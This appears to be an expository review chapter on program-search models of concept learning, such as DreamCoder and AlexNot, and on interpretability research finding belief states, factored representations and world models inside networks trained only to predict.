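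AlexNot, a program searcher, uses hand-made pattern-matchers rather than neural networks to suggest where to look. The pattern-matchers are based on ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests AlexNot on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. AlexNot mutates programs and keeps those that compress the examples best.

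AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with a neural system, it reached 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. Large language models now score far higher on ARC-AGI-2, but AlexNot still shows that a short list of well-chosen starting concepts can make a search feasible. Case and Danger supplied those concepts, so its success is weak evidence about how a learner could acquire them. DreamCoder is better evidence, though people selected its starting primitives too.

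### Whether people's concepts are programs

*Towards a universal language of concepts* argues that programs are a good model of human concepts because people can combine them, name the result, and use it in further combinations. The survey also describes the Rational Rules model, in which a concept is a logical rule, shorter rules are more probable, and a learner infers the rule from examples.

One objection is that the modeller chooses the primitives, and this choice can affect whether the model predicts that people will find a concept hard or easy. For example, if the primitives are "and", "or" and "not", we might write "red or square, but not both" as "(red or square) and not (red and square)", which uses four logical operations. If "exactly one of" is a primitive, the concept takes one operation. The invariance theorem doesn't help much, because a person who learns from three examples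 has too little data to outweigh even a small constant. The survey leaves open which concepts a learner has at the start.

DreamCoder shows that some useful concepts don't have to be primitives. In one experiment, it started with a few basic operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and rebuilt much of the standard vocabulary of modern functional programming. But this took about a year of total processor time for 20 introductory exercises, and Ellis and colleagues don't recommend starting from so little. They would rather build in what children seem to start with, such as systems for representing objects, agents and space. On this view, the choice of primitives is a hypothesis about people, which experiments with infants and comparisons between models can test.

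Another objection is that people's categories are graded. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but a rule such as "has feathers" applies equally to both. A learner that is unsure of the rule can still give graded answers. Suppose it gives "has feathers" a probability of 0.7 and "has feathers and flies" 0.3. It is then certain that a robin belongs to the category, 70% confident that a penguin does, and certain that a bat doesn't. Uncertainty about the rule can't be the whole explanation, because adults who have no doubt that penguins are birds still find them atypical.

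Probabilistic programs do better here. Even with no uncertainty about which program represents the letter A, BPL can give a neat A a higher probability than a distorted one, because the program includes variation in how the letter is drawn. But handwriting is an unusually favourable case, since people produce letters by a sequence of strokes. Birds and games aren't produced that way, and Lake and colleagues accept that richer concepts would require more abstract programs than theirs.

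*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of how people choose what to store. Sixty people built patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from simple shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later tasks. All but two saved at least one. In the two experiments, people needed 3.9 and 4.5 steps per pattern on average, while programs written in the original primitives needed 8.6 and 9.6.

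In the second experiment, the four patterns in each group shared a hidden part. A DreamCoder-style method scores a possible helper by multiplying its size by the number of past solutions that contain it. After the first pattern in a group, the hidden part has occurred only once, so this score favours the whole pattern, which is larger. Someone who expects related patterns would save the hidden part instead. The helpers that participants saved most often compressed the full set of tasks better than those the method chose. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers for future tasks rather than past ones.

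The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The comparison pools the most popular helpers of 30 people, so it may overstate how good any one person's choices were. The researchers also haven't built a model that predicts future tasks in the way they propose. If they are right, the results are evidence against the claim that people only compress what they have seen, but not against the idea that people store pieces of programs.

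### Applying the tests to library routines

We can read a routine directly from DreamCoder's library. Recovering it from a finished program is harder, because the 32-call version of the sorting program contains no call to "nth largest". We can't identify the library from the program's output either, since both versions sort the same lists. Search times are more informative, and Solomonoff suggested that a trainer who no longer understands the machine could note which problems are easy for it and infer which functions it has learned.

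A library routine is clearly a separate part, since other programs can call it and we can delete it. But deleting it may break many of the programs that rely on it. Without the filtering routine, DreamCoder's definitions of the largest and nth largest elements would fail, and so would its sorting program. A tendency stored in the search probabilities may also speed up the search, but it is harder to remove or reuse on its own.

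Two learners that start with the same primitives can always translate each other's routines by writing them out in full. This is weak agreement, because it holds even for useless routines. Whether they choose similar routines depends on their tasks and on how they search. Hernandez Cano and colleagues found considerable overlap between people's helper routines, but their participants had all worked on the same patterns. The researchers also proved that choosing the best single helper is NP-complete even for very simple programs, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Learners with limited time may therefore end up with different libraries even when their tasks and scores are the same.

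Library routines do best on the test of use. Programs call them, so changing a routine changes the results. DreamCoder's text-editing routines also helped with problems that were not in its training set. M has no comparable library. Many of its programs can contain the same subroutine, and a history of solved tasks raises the weight of programs that reuse it, but M has no search for a library to shorten because its definition already includes every program.

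## What has been found inside neural networks trained only to predict

DreamCoder stores routines because its designers gave it a library and a rule for filling it. A neural network trained only to predict the next symbol starts with no library and no labelled variables. Training adjusts its weights so that it assigns higher probability to the symbols that actually came next. If we find a latent variable inside such a network, it probably formed because it helped with prediction.

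### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Some researchers have tried to bring networks closer to Solomonoff induction by training them to predict the outputs of many random programs. The universal mixture M describes the outputs of such programs, and a network's loss is lowest when its forecasts match the frequencies in the outputs it trains on. With unlimited programs, running time and network size, and perfect training, the forecasts would approach those of M, rescaled to add up to 1.

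Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this within strict limits in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). Their programs used a language with seven instructions and ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. They trained several kinds of network on about 64 million sequences. The networks included transformers, which can look back at every earlier symbol in a window, and LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and carry forward a fixed amount of memory.

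On average, every network predicted the outputs better than a bound based on the length of the program that generated them. M would beat this bound too, because it adds up the weights of all programs that print the same output, so beating it doesn't show how close the networks are to M. A stricter test used sources where the next bit depends on a varying number of recent bits, since we can compute the ideal Bayesian mixture for these. The largest transformer and LSTM trained on such sources matched this mixture. But the transformers failed on sequences four times longer than those in training, whereas Solomonoff's error bound covers an infinite sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share M's universality.

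*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used random neural networks in place of random programs. An LSTM with random weights turns random characters into a sequence with some structure, and further random LSTMs can add more. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million such sequences, then tested them on data from other sources. They predicted Wikipedia text, a German book and program code better than a simple model that predicts each character from up to five before it, but they didn't beat that model on most of the artificial sources. One of these repeatedly prints six random bits and then the same six in reverse, so a short program can predict half the symbols with certainty. The transformers didn't solve it, and Bloem concedes that a truly universal predictor would.

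*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how many of the ideal predictor's guarantees still hold when a network only approximates it. Grau-Moya and Bloem measured how well their networks predict, but not how those networks represent the data. The evidence about representations comes from networks trained on simpler data sources, for which we know what an ideal predictor would keep track of.

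### Belief states in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states, which give the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. At each position in its input, a transformer has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it, and the final version determines the forecast. The method has four steps:

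1. Train a transformer on a process with known hidden states. One choice was the mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols.
2. Run every possible input through the trained network and record the residual stream, which had 64 numbers.
3. Compute the correct belief state for each input. If η is the belief state so far, the next one after symbol x is η T⁽ˣ⁾, rescaled to add up to 1. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one.
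4. Use linear regression to find weights W and constants c that bring Wa + c as close as possible to the correct belief state, where a is the recorded list of numbers.

A regression like this is called a linear probe. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, and the correct belief states for mess3 form a fractal in that triangle. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief state went with which input, the probe put every input near the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone didn't produce the fractal.

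For mess3, however, a linear formula converts the forecast for the next symbol into the belief state, so a network that represented only its forecasts would have passed the same test. The process that emits two random bits and then compares them is more informative, because its belief states can differ while the next-symbol forecast stays the same. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of different belief states. The distances between the correct belief states explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while differences in the next-symbol forecast explained 31%. The belief states could be read only from all the layers together.

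This result wasn't inevitable. A transformer doesn't have to carry the first random bit forward, because it can look back at that bit when needed. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing belief states linearly.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied how transformers compute belief states. Bayesian updating goes one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. The team found that attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions, carry out a restricted, parallel version of Bayesian updating. After adjusting the theory for this restriction, they could predict details such as how much each head draws on each earlier position.

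### Whether independent factors get separate representations

Suppose two independent processes, each with three hidden states, run side by side. A joint belief state has a probability for each of the nine combinations, which takes eight free numbers because the probabilities sum to one. Two separate belief states take two free numbers each, or four in total. Because the processes are independent, we can multiply the separate probabilities to get the joint ones, so keeping the belief states separate loses no information.

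*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five such processes. Each of the 432 possible tokens stood for one combination of their outputs, and nothing in a token showed that it had parts. The joint belief state varies in 242 dimensions, while the five separate belief states vary in 10 in total. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, whereas joint belief states would have needed 135 to reach the same share. Varying one process at a time mainly changed the residual stream along two directions, which were nearly at right angles to those of the other processes. Much larger networks, with enough dimensions to represent the joint belief state, gave similar results.

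Another experiment added noise by sometimes replacing a token with a random one. Separate records for the five processes are then no longer exact, because a token that is implausible for one process is more likely to be noise, and so is weaker evidence about the other four too. Early in training, the networks still used about ten dimensions, and at higher noise levels they gradually added more. This suggests that training favours separate factors at first, even when that makes predictions somewhat less accurate. But as with mess3, each factor's belief state corresponds exactly to a forecast for its part of the next token, so the experiments can't show whether the networks separate hidden states or only forecasts.

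*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to processes that influence each other. Two simulated agents take turns, and each one's output is the other's input. An observer who sees every output can still keep a separate belief state for each agent if the agents' hidden states were independent at the start. A linear probe recovered both belief states from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit.

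The researchers then replaced the network's representation of one agent's belief state with one taken from a different sequence. This moved the network's forecasts about 98% of the way to those that the new combination of beliefs implies. The method didn't work well for some of the processes they tried.

With five agents passing messages in a ring, separate belief states need 40 numbers, while a joint belief state needs 59,048. The networks again used about as many dimensions as separate belief states need. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's messages, the advantage of separate belief states shrank, because an observer who has to guess the missing messages can no longer treat the two agents separately. The correct belief state then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the number the trained networks used rose from 16 to 27 on average.

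### Decoding a variable and showing that the network uses it

A linear probe shows that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the network computed the variable. Suppose a network stores two bits, a and b, and for some unrelated purpose also stores "a and b", which is 1 only if both bits are 1. A probe can then recover whether the bits differ, because

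(a differs from b) = a + b − 2 (a and b)

although nothing in the network makes that comparison. This becomes more likely as the number of stored quantities grows. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cites the result that, with enough random features of an input, a linear formula can recover arbitrarily complex functions of it.

Overfitting is a serious problem when probing large networks. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six openly available language models with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of which are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. The largest residual streams had 4,096 numbers, and the researchers fitted each probe to only 1,000 positions. A probe with that many adjustable weights can fit its training data almost regardless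 of what the network represents, so only its score on new positions is informative. For every pairing of language model and hidden Markov model, the best score on new positions was between 0.83 and 0.99.

The case for belief states rests more on two comparisons than on the high scores themselves. When the researchers used sequences of independent random symbols, probes still did surprisingly well, for three of the four families of process, at recovering the belief states that the last few symbols would imply. The real sequences usually gave higher scores, roughly in line with what the theory predicts. For two families, the residual stream also revealed more about the belief state than the correct next-symbol forecast does.

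The forecasts of the model examined most closely were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols, although the model's residual stream contained enough information for more accurate forecasts.

To find out whether a network uses a variable, we have to change the variable and see what happens. Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state in the last ten positions with a different one. When they did this in the later layers, the models' forecasts moved towards those the new belief state implies. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect. But a belief state includes the next-symbol forecast, so the change may have worked through that part alone. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

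A probe's success or failure at decoding a variable in a layer doesn't establish whether the model uses it there. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), probes could still read a recommendation model's beliefs in upper layers where changing them no longer affected what it recommended. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In 5 of them, adding a particular vector steered the output even though three decoding methods had failed to find the answer, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a variable is absent.

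### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Belief-state experiments start from a process designed to have hidden states. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained on planetary orbits learns the physics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999.

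They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The best formula was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) for one sample of solar systems and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law each time.

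The test was arguably harder than it needed to be. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from its positions because mass has almost no effect on a planet's path around a much heavier sun. But that difficulty can't explain why none of the formulas made the force inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

Exact prediction also doesn't require a variable for force. A predictor has to keep track of the planet's position and velocity and the strength of the sun's pull, because the future of the orbit depends on them. It can work out the rest from Johannes Kepler's rule that planets move in ellipses, which predates Newton's theory. The failure to find Newton's law is therefore compatible with the belief-state results. It shows that one good way of predicting orbits lacked a concept that physicists find useful for many other problems.

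Vafa and colleagues ran a more general test on the board game Othello, using networks trained on lists of moves. They randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board position, trained a network further on a few examples, and checked its answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position. Across many random assignments, it should not consistently give the same answer for two different positions. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. Each cell gives the score for a network with no earlier training on Othello, followed by the score for one trained to predict moves.

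| Network | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Learning to predict moves made most of the networks treat the same board more consistently, but it made all of them worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same legal moves. An exact predictor couldn't treat such boards as equivalent, because they can allow different moves later. The networks may not be exact predictors, or they may distinguish the boards somewhere internally, but training on a few new examples doesn't use that distinction.

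### What it took to get Newtonian forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random vector, so the network had to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues mapped the trained network's vectors back to coordinates, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points, which is a poor basis for computing distances.

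They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. The resulting transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. To get Newtonian forces, they also had to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

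A network that sees only the last few positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, but it can use this formula if it works out the acceleration from the planet's position. With a short window, the network formed representations of gravitational force.

Vafa and colleagues' result is therefore not a general limit on transformers. But the short window built in the designers' knowledge that the laws of motion are local in time. The simplified orbits also used a single fixed strength for the sun's pull, which made the law easier to find. These choices partly determined which concept the learner formed, as the choice of primitives does in a program library.

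### Networks with the same output and different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but are organised very differently inside. It suggests that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are "fractured", meaning that information that belongs together is split into redundant pieces, and "entangled", meaning that behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

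For the picture of two red squares, a fractured network might store "red" separately for each square, so that changing one copy leaves the other square red. In an entangled network, moving the first square might also change the colour of the second. Either network could draw the original picture perfectly. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as two representations that are equivalent on everything we observe but respond differently to interventions.

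The experiments with separate factors are counterexamples to the strongest version of this hypothesis, since ordinary training produced an orderly representation that the researchers had predicted. However, the experiments used small networks and unlimited artificial data from processes built from a few clean parts. Shai and colleagues argue that larger networks are under more pressure to separate factors, because a joint representation of a complex world would never fit in the network. This is a reason to expect some division into parts, but the parts might still be fractured or overlap.

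### The four tests inside trained networks

Belief states do well on recovery in the small experiments. The probe for mess3 has only 195 numbers, so it can't be computing much itself. But to fit a probe, we need to know the correct value of the variable for each input, and nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. Ehrlich and colleagues regard finding belief states without such a list as the crucial next step. Condensation's score for sets of features is one proposed aid.

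The factors pass a limited version of the separateness test, because we can replace the belief state for one agent and leave the other agent's in place. But a direction in the residual stream is less self-contained than a library routine. The same weights may serve several factors, and nobody could extract a direction and run it alone.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai found the same geometry of beliefs in transformers, LSTMs and simple recurrent networks (*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, 2025). This is good evidence that the belief state depends more on the data than on the type of network. It is less certain that different networks would divide the belief state into the same parts. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents influencing each other, but a process may have several such descriptions,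 and they don't know which one a transformer would tend to use.

The evidence on use supports one of the test's two conditions better than the other. The replacement experiments show that forecasts can depend on belief states. The orbit and Othello experiments tested whether what a network has learned carries over to new tasks, with poor results. The Othello networks that relied more on the board also did better when Vafa and colleagues trained them on related tasks, such as working out which colour had more pieces.
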